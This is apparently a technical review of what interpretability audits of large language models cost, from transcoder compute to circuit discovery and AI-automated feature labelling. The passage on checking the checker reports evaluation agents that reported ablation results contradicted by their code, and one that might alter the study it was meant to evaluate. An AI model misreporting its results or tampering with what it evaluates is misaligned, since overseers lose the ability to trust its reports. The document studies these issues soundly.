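A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish the computation in the first row within the three months or so between major releases, so time is not the main obstacle. It would take ten days at half speed, or about nine weeks if it ran as inefficiently as the Llama run. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the half-speed run would cost about $4.6 million. A company that has just trained such a model can presumably afford this, but most outside auditors can't.

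Memory is a separate problem. The dictionary in the first row would have 23 trillion parameters, about 22 times as many as Kimi K2. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 46 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 570 H100s, and training would have to store other data as well.

The training data also takes up space, because a CLT learns from the input and output of every MLP layer on every token. Draye and colleagues recorded about 20 terabytes of activity from 300 million tokens and compressed it to about 4. Scaled up in proportion, the K2 run would produce about 27 petabytes, or 5 after compression. A developer could avoid most of the storage by rerunning the model to generate the data as training proceeds. Running K2 once on 30 billion tokens takes about $2\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, a two-thousandth of the compute needed to train the dictionary.

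The model's total parameter count doesn't appear in the formula. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 but the same width, and 93 layers instead of 61. A dictionary with the same number of features, trained on the same number of tokens, would therefore need only 1.5 times as much computing. K3 also uses more than three times as many active parameters, so its pretraining took more than three times as much computing per token, and the dictionary's computing would probably have shrunk relative to the model's. But if both features and tokens had to grow in line with total parameters, the dictionary would need 11 times as much computing as K2's. Whether computing keeps pace thus depends mostly on how many features a larger model requires.

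### Ways to reduce the cost

Most of the computation in training a CLT is wasted on inactive features. A typical token activates a few hundred features, but a simple implementation also multiplies by the decoder vectors of the millions that are inactive. Software that skips these, known as a sparse kernel, could in principle reduce the FLOPs by a factor of up to half the number of layers, according to Ameisen and colleagues, who had not implemented it. For Kimi K2 the factor would be about 30 (last row of the table). The encoder would still have to check every feature to determine which ones are active.

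The savings achieved so far are smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Each training step ran 2.9 times faster on 128 GPUs, compared with a theoretical limit of 18 times. Part of this speed-up came from dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently, which reduced memory traffic and communication and gave a factor of 1.9 on its own. Even at the faster speed, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU-hours if each timed step covered one batch of 8,192 tokens, whereas the formula gives about 1,000 H100-hours for a dictionary of this size without any sparse computation. The same 2.9-fold speed-up would reduce the K2 example to about 800,000 hours.

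Sparse kernels also help only when few enough features are active. Draye and colleagues found that this threshold rises with the size of the dictionary, from about 20 active features when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the model to about 100 when it was 32 times as wide. Their library starts with ordinary computation and switches to sparse kernels once the number of active features falls below the threshold.

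Developers can also save compute by choosing a training method that wastes fewer runs and fewer features. The original CLTs control the number of active features through a penalty, but developers can't predict how many features a given penalty will leave active. Finding the right setting can take several complete training runs. Zhuo and colleagues instead fix the total at 360 active features per token, with their distribution over the layers learned in training. In their comparison, 41% of the features in the penalty-based dictionary were dead, meaning that they had not activated in the last 8 million or so training tokens, compared with 3% when the total was fixed.

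Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, need two vectors per feature, compared with 32 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a model of K2's depth. The same number of features therefore takes a sixteenth as much computing, but gives a worse dictionary. A per-layer set has to represent the same idea again in layer after layer, so it needs many more features to match a CLT's quality, and those extra features use up most of the saving. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs at equal training compute, without sparse kernels, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others.

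### How many features are enough?

No one has a count of the features in a large model. What researchers can measure is how quickly the reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows. Zhuo and colleagues trained dictionaries with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, keeping everything else the same, and found a power law:

$$\text{unexplained variance}\propto m^{-0.16}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features per layer, and the unexplained variance is the share of the variation in MLP outputs that the dictionary misses. Each doubling of the dictionary's size reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. The researchers note that the trend is similar to one that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2024 for sparse autoencoders, which are simpler dictionaries that reconstruct a model's activity at a single place.

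At this rate, large improvements would require much larger dictionaries. The largest of these dictionaries had 1.2 million features in total and left 27% of the variance unexplained. Halving that would take about 90 million features, 76 times as many, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Reducing it to 10% would take about 600 million. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the fourfold range over which the trend was measured, and the real curve could bend in either direction. Zhuo and colleagues say that the cost of training kept them from trying larger sizes.

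The average also hides large differences between layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Allowing active features to shift to the difficult layers during training reduced the unexplained variance in those five by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

Better reconstruction improved the graphs modestly. On 100 prompts, the dictionary with the fixed total had an average replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. The penalty-based dictionary left 32% of the variance unexplained but still scored 0.589 and 0.897, probably because it had more active features per token (452 against 360), which gave the graph more paths. An auditor who lacks the compute for a larger dictionary can allow more active features instead. Doubling them reduced the unexplained variance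 by about 9%, but also makes every graph larger.

A low average error doesn't show that a dictionary captures rare concepts. Training aims to reduce the total error, and a feature that is useful once in a billion tokens hardly affects that total. Such a concept would appear only about 30 times in a run of 30 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues partly attribute their remaining error to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model may represent. The training method can make this worse. Zhuo and colleagues tested a variant that sets an activation threshold for each feature after training. The thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, which then failed to activate when they should have. Rare features may be the important ones for a safety audit, since a model might pursue a hidden goal only in unusual circumstances. Auditors can add examples of the circumstances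 that worry them to the dictionary's training data, but this doesn't help with circumstances nobody has thought of.

Open dictionaries are still far smaller than Anthropic's.

| Model | Type of dictionary | Features per layer | Features in total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 65,536 | 1.0 million | Draye and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | CLT | 32,768 | 1.2 million | Zhuo and colleagues |
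| Qwen3-8B | per-layer transcoders | 163,840 | 5.9 million | *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* |
| Gemma 3 27B | sparse autoencoders | 16,384 | 1.0 million | *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (not open) | CLT | – | 30 million | Ameisen and colleagues |

The per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 are public, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to study how models plan ahead. The dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B come from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025 and which also includes dictionaries of other widths. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used the ones listed here at every layer of the model. CLTs are available for fewer models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covered models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it used CLTs only for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Kimi K3 has a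 hundred times as many parameters as the largest model of known size in this table.

### The cost of each graph

Once a dictionary exists, the computing needed to build a graph depends on the prompt. The software runs one backward pass through the model for each active feature, tracing back from that feature to find the edges that lead into it. The total computing is therefore proportional to the number of features active on the prompt, and the backward passes account for most of it.

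If Kimi K2 had 235 active features per token, as Haiku did, a 100-token prompt would have 23,500, and each backward pass would take at most about $6.5\times10^{12}$ FLOPs. The whole graph would need about $1.5\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or five minutes on one H100 at half speed. In practice K2 needs many processors just to hold its weights, so the five minutes is a measure of total work. Tracing about 27 million such prompts would take as much compute as the dictionary in the first row of the K2 table.

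Computing time grows with the square of the prompt's length, because each extra token adds features to trace and makes each backward pass longer. At 1,000 tokens a graph would take about 8.5 hours, and at 10,000 tokens about 850 hours. Kimi K3 accepts more than a million tokens, and an AI agent working on a long task can produce a very long record.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this for long prompts by starting at the output and repeatedly tracing back from whichever features seem most influential so far, stopping after a set number. With 1,000 features, the graph for 10,000 tokens would take about 22 minutes instead of 850 hours. The auditor loses some coverage, because everything beyond the explored features counts as error.

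### Finding circuits without a dictionary

Older methods work on attention heads and layers and need no dictionary. They treat the model as a network of these components joined by edges and look for the edges that matter for one task, such as choosing the right name in the sentence about Mary and John.

ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates Wang and colleagues' test of swapping in values from a contrasting prompt. It tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect performance on the task. Seth and colleagues explain that this takes one forward pass for every candidate edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if one counts the inputs to queries, keys and values separately. Kimi K2 has about 23 million by the same count, even with all the experts in a layer treated as one component. Each pass also takes about 280 times as much computing, so the whole search takes about 200,000 times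 as much. With 200 example prompts of 20 tokens each, ACDC would need about 3,300 H100-hours to find one circuit in K2.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every such replacement at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$s(u\to v)=(x_u-x_u')^\top\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the contrasting prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures performance on the task. The first factor is how much the signal would change, and the second is how sensitive the result is to a small change at $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply these values for all edges, whatever their number. On the same 200 prompts, K2 would need about two seconds of H100 time.

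The score assumes that a change's effect is proportional to its size, which is rarely true of large changes in a neural network. A more careful version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, and it needs more computing as the number of points increases. Seth and colleagues recommend this version as the default.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off between speed and quality. Using one H100, the researchers searched GPT-2 small for the name-choosing circuit and compared the results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

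| Method | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 4 seconds | 0.698 |
| Attribution patching, then edge pruning | 1,579 seconds | 0.759 |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 seconds | 0.772 |

Edge pruning learns which edges to keep by training an on-off switch for each one. It took about 700 times as long as attribution patching and was more accurate. At the level of sparsity Gu and colleagues tested, attribution patching dropped some important heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. These heads work together, so each looks unimportant on its own. Gu and colleagues' combined method first uses attribution patching to discard clearly irrelevant edges, then prunes what is left. It kept those heads and took 46% less time than pruning alone. They tested it on one task in one small model. Other researchers have scaled edge pruning to a model with 13 billion parameters.

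A newer method, CircuitLasso, avoids interventions and backward passes altogether. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the model once on a set of prompts and record the activity of its components. They then predict each component's activity as a weighted sum of the activity of earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero:

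$$\hat{A}=\arg\min_A\;\lVert X-A^\top X\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

$X$ is the recorded activity, $A$ contains the weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The weights that remain are the edges of the circuit. On a benchmark of 16 artificial circuits and the name-choosing task, the method was as accurate as attribution patching and took much less time.

CircuitLasso only observes the model, so it finds which components vary together. This is weaker evidence of causation than changing one component and measuring the effect on another. Yin and colleagues accept this limitation and aim to map dependencies rather than measure each causal effect. CircuitLasso also produces one circuit for a whole task, so it can't explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt.

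The method's low computing requirements may not hold for frontier models either. It can use dictionary features as components, and Yin and colleagues tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. But the number of possible weights between two layers is the square of the number of features in each. A dictionary with 100 million features spread over K2's 61 layers has 1.6 million per layer. That makes 2.7 trillion possible weights for one pair of layers, more than twice the number of parameters in K2. An auditor would have to restrict the search to features active on the task.

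None of these computing requirements include the work of preparing prompts. Attribution patching and ACDC need pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour under study, and Seth and colleagues describe writing these pairs as the practical bottleneck that has confined most circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

### Is finding circuits a hard problem in principle?

The fast methods above are shortcuts, and complexity theory gives reason to expect that no shortcut always works. A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ possible subsets, so nobody can check every subset of even the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable even for plain MLP networks. Under standard assumptions,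 no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. For some versions, even getting close to the best answer is intractable.

These results concern the worst case across all possible networks, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle, so they don't show that trained language models are hard to analyse. Many problems that are intractable in theory, such as scheduling and route planning, have methods that work well in practice. The name-choosing circuit may be an example, since edge pruning recovered much of it in under an hour. A circuit can also be useful without being the smallest possible, so auditors can ask easier questions, some of which Adolfi and colleagues proved are tractable. Other research, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), looks for automated methods of circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

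The theory matters more when an auditor wants to rule something out, because a fast search that finds one route to a behaviour can miss others, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

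## How much human work does it take, and can AI do it?

Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2025 that they needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a slightly lower estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, where they say that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Reading the graph is the slow part, since building one for a short prompt takes minutes of processor time.

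Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. A reader typically starts at the output and works back through the most influential features, looking at the texts that activate each one most. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tend to promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the reader may have to check what they connect to. The reader then groups features that play the same part and revises the groups until the graph makes sense.

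### The cost by hand

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each graph explains only one of them. At three hours per graph, reading a graph for every token of a 10,000-token reasoning trace would take 30,000 hours, or 15 person-years. Labelling all 30 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take a person 250 years of full-time work, at one minute per feature. The last column of the table shows how many people would have to work full-time to finish in three months, roughly the time between major releases.

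| Task | Time per item | Hours | Person-years | People needed for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 graphs | 1 hour | 10,000 | 5 | 20 |
| Reading 10,000 graphs | 3 hours | 30,000 | 15 | 60 |
| Labelling 30 million features | 1 minute | 500,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Labelling 100 million features | 1 minute | 1.7 million | 830 | 3,300 |

The figures for graphs could be too high or too low. Many tokens are predictable, and neighbouring tokens probably share much of their circuitry, so an auditor is unlikely to read 10,000 graphs from scratch. But the figure of three hours per graph applies to short prompts, and a token near the end of a trace has thousands of tokens before it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. If the failures take as long as the successes, each graph that explains something takes about 12 hours.

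Labels can be reused in every graph made with the same dictionary, but a new model generally needs a new dictionary and therefore new labels.

### How AI labels a feature

Automated interpretation is the use of AI models to write and test descriptions of features, neurons or circuits. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in 2023, for neurons. For a feature, it works like this:

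1. Software runs the model on a large body of text and keeps the passages on which the feature is most active, with the active tokens marked.
2. An AI model called the explainer reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of Texas".
3. Another AI model, the simulator, receives the description and some passages without the marks. It predicts how active the feature is on each token.
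4. Software compares the predictions with the feature's real activity and gives the description a score.

The score is usually a correlation. If $a_i$ is the real activity on token $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted activity, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and a score near 0 means the description doesn't help predict it.

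Predicting a number for every token is laborious, so many later methods only test whether a judge can use the description to tell if the feature is present in a passage. Paulo and colleagues extended automated labelling to millions of features in 2024. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for this work, treats a description as a classifier. A good description has high recall (it identifies most of the passages that activate the feature) and high precision (it picks out few others). If a feature is active on 100 passages, and a judge using the description selects 90 of them along with 60 wrong ones, recall is 90% and precision is 60%, so the description is probably too broad.

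Patel and colleagues tested how well AI can describe features. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe features of Gemma 2 2B using five passages per feature and the tokens each feature most promotes or suppresses. Given a description and ten passages, five of which activated the feature, an AI judge picked the right passages 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Given the evidence for a feature and ten descriptions, the judge chose the right description 80% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

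A list of passages shows where a feature is active but not which earlier words made it active. *ADAG* examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, and found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. The *ADAG* pipeline therefore also gives the explainer measurements of how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely next token. Other recent methods let an agent experiment on a neuron before describing it, or train natural language autoencoders to put a model's activity into words.

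All this costs little. Patel and colleagues paid about 60 cents to describe and group the roughly 585 features in a typical graph, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, 30 million features would cost about $31,000, and 10,000 such graphs about $6,000. These sums exclude the computing needed to collect the passages, which Patel and colleagues took from Neuronpedia. Graphs of long prompts would also cost more because they would contain more features. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be far below the salaries for 250 person-years.

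### AI labels compared with human ones

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. A year later, *ADAG* compared an AI model's descriptions of eight groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit with an expert's, and the model's scored about as well or better. Descriptions of what activated a group averaged 0.77 for the AI model and 0.78 for the expert. Descriptions of what a group did to the output averaged 0.81 for the AI model and 0.65 for the expert.

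The test favoured the AI model because the experiment kept the best-scoring of the model's 20 attempts at each description. The model also didn't beat the expert on every group. The expert scored 0.67 for describing what activates the "say Austin" group, while the model scored 0.44.

### Reading whole graphs

Reading a graph requires labeling its features and then deciding which ones belong together. Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method good enough for the second step. Several teams have since tried to automate it, mostly on the Dallas prompt and similar prompts.

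Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, test features on new sentences. Birardi had earlier spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand from printouts. In the automated version, a language model suggests concepts that might matter, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person approves the list. Software then writes a short probe sentence for each concept and records how every feature responds. A feature that consistently peaks on "Dallas" gets the label "Dallas", and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" gets "Say (Austin)".

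On five prompts to Gemma 2 2B, the features selected this way had an average completeness of 0.83 and an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for the full graphs. These scores depend almost entirely on which features the method keeps, rather than on how it groups or names them. The method also failed on a French version of a prompt about opposites until Birardi and Paulo added French probe sentences and made some corrections by hand.

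Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method, asking GPT-5 mini to group the features by their descriptions. The model first proposes groups for the 50 most influential features. It then sorts the remaining features into those groups in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. It is not given the features' layers or the graph's edges.

They ran this on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of the graphs, the AI model produced a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group made the correct capital less likely and amplifying it made it more likely, so the groups were causally relevant. On 15 other graphs that people had annotated, the automated groups scored about as well as the human ones or better.

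Patel and colleagues also used the method to search for interesting circuits. They annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and read the ten rated highest, two of which were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model may have been planning to name a river. Reading ten graphs instead of 1,000 saves a great deal of labour, but no human read the other 990, so the search would have missed any interesting circuits that GPT-5.4 rated too low.

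*ADAG* groups neurons by what they do. For each pair of neurons, the pipeline measures how similar their inputs are ($u$) and how similar their effects on the output are ($v$), sets negative values to zero, and combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

$S$ is high only when both similarities are high, so it separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. In the Dallas circuit, silencing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%.

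The pipeline also analysed a case closer to a safety audit. A user in a hurry tells Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that there are five pills left over from breakfast and asks which to take next, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers divided the neurons involved into 20 labelled groups, changed the activity of individual groups, and counted harmful replies among 50 samples. Silencing 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, as the label would suggest.

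Other labels would have misled an auditor who read them without running the experiments. Silencing a group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share of harmful replies to 56%, when an auditor would have expected it to fall. A group labelled "urgent medication reminders" seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general.

### Agents that run experiments

An AI agent can in principle run such experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues built one called HyVE that works through a circuit one component at a time. It observes when the component is active, proposes a role for it, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and writes and runs the code. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

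Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as counting, sorting or spotting spam words. The right explanation of each component is therefore known, and the agent can't have read it in a published paper. The circuits have about two components on average, and the agent is told which ones they are. It assigns each component one of five general roles and describes it in words. An agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time.

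The researchers then gave three of the models a circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Role correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Overall task identified | Code ran without error | Correct on Llama 3 8B (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 |
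| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | – |

The three stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses and failed more often at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its attempts to run code ended in an error. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer such errors.

The last column is more worrying for an auditor. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the artificial circuits best but got seven of the ten components wrong in the real model, because it often mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One real circuit is a small sample, but it shows that a good score on artificial circuits may not carry over to a real one.

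### What researchers learned from addition

Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their feature labels. They ran every two-digit addition problem and plotted exactly when each feature was active. They then compared each plot with the label they would have given the feature from ordinary text, and found numerous mistakes in the labels.

In one case, the researchers thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A number ending in 5 follows whenever either kind of feature is active, so their example passages look the same. Only a problem such as 7 + 8 tells them apart, because it would activate just the more general feature. The researchers also confused features that estimate the size of a sum with different degrees of precision. Some features seemed to respond only to certain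 numbers, but this was because those numbers were common in the text.

The usual scores might not expose a mistake like this. A judge who believed the feature meant "sums ending in 5" would correctly pick out every passage with a 6 and a 9, and would go wrong only if the quiz included 7 + 8 or a similar sum. Most quizzes draw their wrong answers from other features without looking for near misses.

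Patel and colleagues tested this weakness by running their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and having an AI judge sort the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names, less than 1%, referred to a mechanism of arithmetic. About two-thirds referred to something visible in the problem, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and most of the rest referred to a kind of number in the output. The groups still scored well on a sample of 20 of these problems, where a judge could pick the member of a group out of ten features 87% of the time, against 10% by chance.

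These labels were vague rather than false. A group called "plus sign" may well contain features that respond to plus signs, but the name doesn't explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure a group's coherence but not whether it reveals anything about the mechanism.

Addition is an easy case for labelling. Ameisen and colleagues think their labels must be worse for the dozens of slightly different features that concern refusing a request, which a safety auditor would care about. They suggest that labelling at this level of detail may require automated methods that outperform people.

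### Who checks the checker?

Explanations written by AI models need to be checked, and comparing them with published human work seems the natural way to do it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that researchers had already explained, in models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The agent made about 14 experimental calls per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But the same model's explanations also often matched when it read a fixed set of results once, without designing any experiments.

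A deeper problem with the comparison was that Claude had evidently learned the published answer in training. Without any data, it could list the heads in the name-choosing circuit of GPT-2 small and say what they do. To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results. Accuracy dropped substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't working from memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the agent was filling some of the gaps from memory.

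The human answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, and in a check on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The agent would have lost points if it had been scored against the published label.

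Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They measured the effect of every swap and scored each grouping from −1 to 1. A higher score means that heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. For the name-choosing circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's 0.03 on average, and random groups −0.28. The test can show that the heads in a group belong together, but not that the description of what they do is correct.

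AI judges are another option, and people can check them on a small sample. Khan and colleagues had two people rate 68 component descriptions, and the AI judges agreed with them substantially (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But a judge that reads only the final explanation can miss how the agent arrived at it. On 31 of the artificial circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same model. Both identified the overall task 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

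Checking the process behind an interpretability study means rerunning the work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, which runs a study's code, while a separate agent verifies the replicated results. Its developers had to restrict the agent's file access after noticing that it might change the study it was meant to evaluate. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same system, mentions agents that reported ablation studies (experiments that switch off a component) that the code contradicted. It also warns that there are no tools yet for evaluating the evaluator agents.

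Optimists argue that experiments on the model can end this regress by settling questions without relying on anyone's opinion. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that safety-relevant progress in automating interpretability is likely, and its case relies crucially on such automatic verification. It adds that simple automation may help only with safety problems whose objectives are well specified. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* goes further and predicts that researchers will soon be able to turn computing into interpretability progress at a predictable rate, with AI agents playing a major part.

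Verification works best for narrow predictions. An agent can test whether suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely, and can repeat the test thousands of times without human help. Designing an experiment is harder for a claim such as "this group of features represents a hidden goal", because the test has to include the situations in which the goal would matter.

AI has therefore taken over most of the work of labelling and grouping features, but people still have to do much of the checking. In Patel and colleagues' quiz, the AI judge failed to match about one feature in five to its description. The judge makes mistakes too, so this isn't the error rate of the labels. But if a fifth of 30 million labels each needed one minute of human attention, the work would take 50 person-years, or 200 people working for three months. Rereading the same passages for a minute would not have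 caught the mistake about 6 + 9 either. In connectomics, people similarly moved from tracing cells to correcting the tracings made by software, and automated proofreading then began to take over some of the corrections.

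## Could a different unit of analysis make the audit smaller?

Researchers train dictionaries because they think a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. For a trillion-parameter model, that training could take more computing than the model's pretraining did. Researchers at Goodfire argued in late 2026 that most neurons are interpretable. If they are right, auditors would not need to train dictionaries. A group at OpenAI instead trained models whose circuits are small from the start.

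### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early interpretability research studied individual neurons, mostly in image models. Many matched recognisable concepts, but others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In his October 2026 Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

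The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose that a layer has to store more concepts than it has neurons. It can give each concept $i$ a direction $v_i$ of length one in the space of neuron activity, and add up the directions of whichever concepts are present, with strengths $a_i$. Reading concept $i$ back out then gives

$$v_i^\top\sum_j a_j v_j = a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,v_i^\top v_j$$

The last sum is interference from the other concepts. It stays small if few concepts are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small artificial networks store concepts this way when the concepts rarely occur together. The concepts that share a neuron in such a network need not be related, so a person looking at one neuron sees an arbitrary mixture.

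A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, though. The neuron may instead track a single concept the observer doesn't know, a possibility raised in the discussion of the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. To someone who had never heard of entropy, a neuron that tracked it would seem to respond to several unrelated things, including the mixing of two gases.

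### The argument that researchers misread the evidence

Cammarata thinks that much of the field, himself included, misread the early examples. Several came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in it that became the standard illustration of superposition. The network appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing recovers the feature from that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he now believes it responds to a V shape found in both.

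He also retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The original has almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Superposition would instead predict that small networks are the most likely to pack unrelated concepts together. But an image classifier has much less to store than a language model, so this is weak evidence about Claude or Kimi.

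Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the mixture looks arbitrary unless you've seen how it developed.

His numbers for language models count poles rather than neurons. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

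$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x)$$

The neuron has its own vectors $g$ and $u$. The SiLU function passes large positive values through almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The neuron then adds $h$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Since $h$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can add or subtract that vector, and each sign is called a pole.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. For example, one neuron activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines.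 Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

### Goodfire's tests on one model

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token, the model's average next-token prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

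That means keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces. The experiment left the shared expert, which runs on every token, unchanged. Including that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

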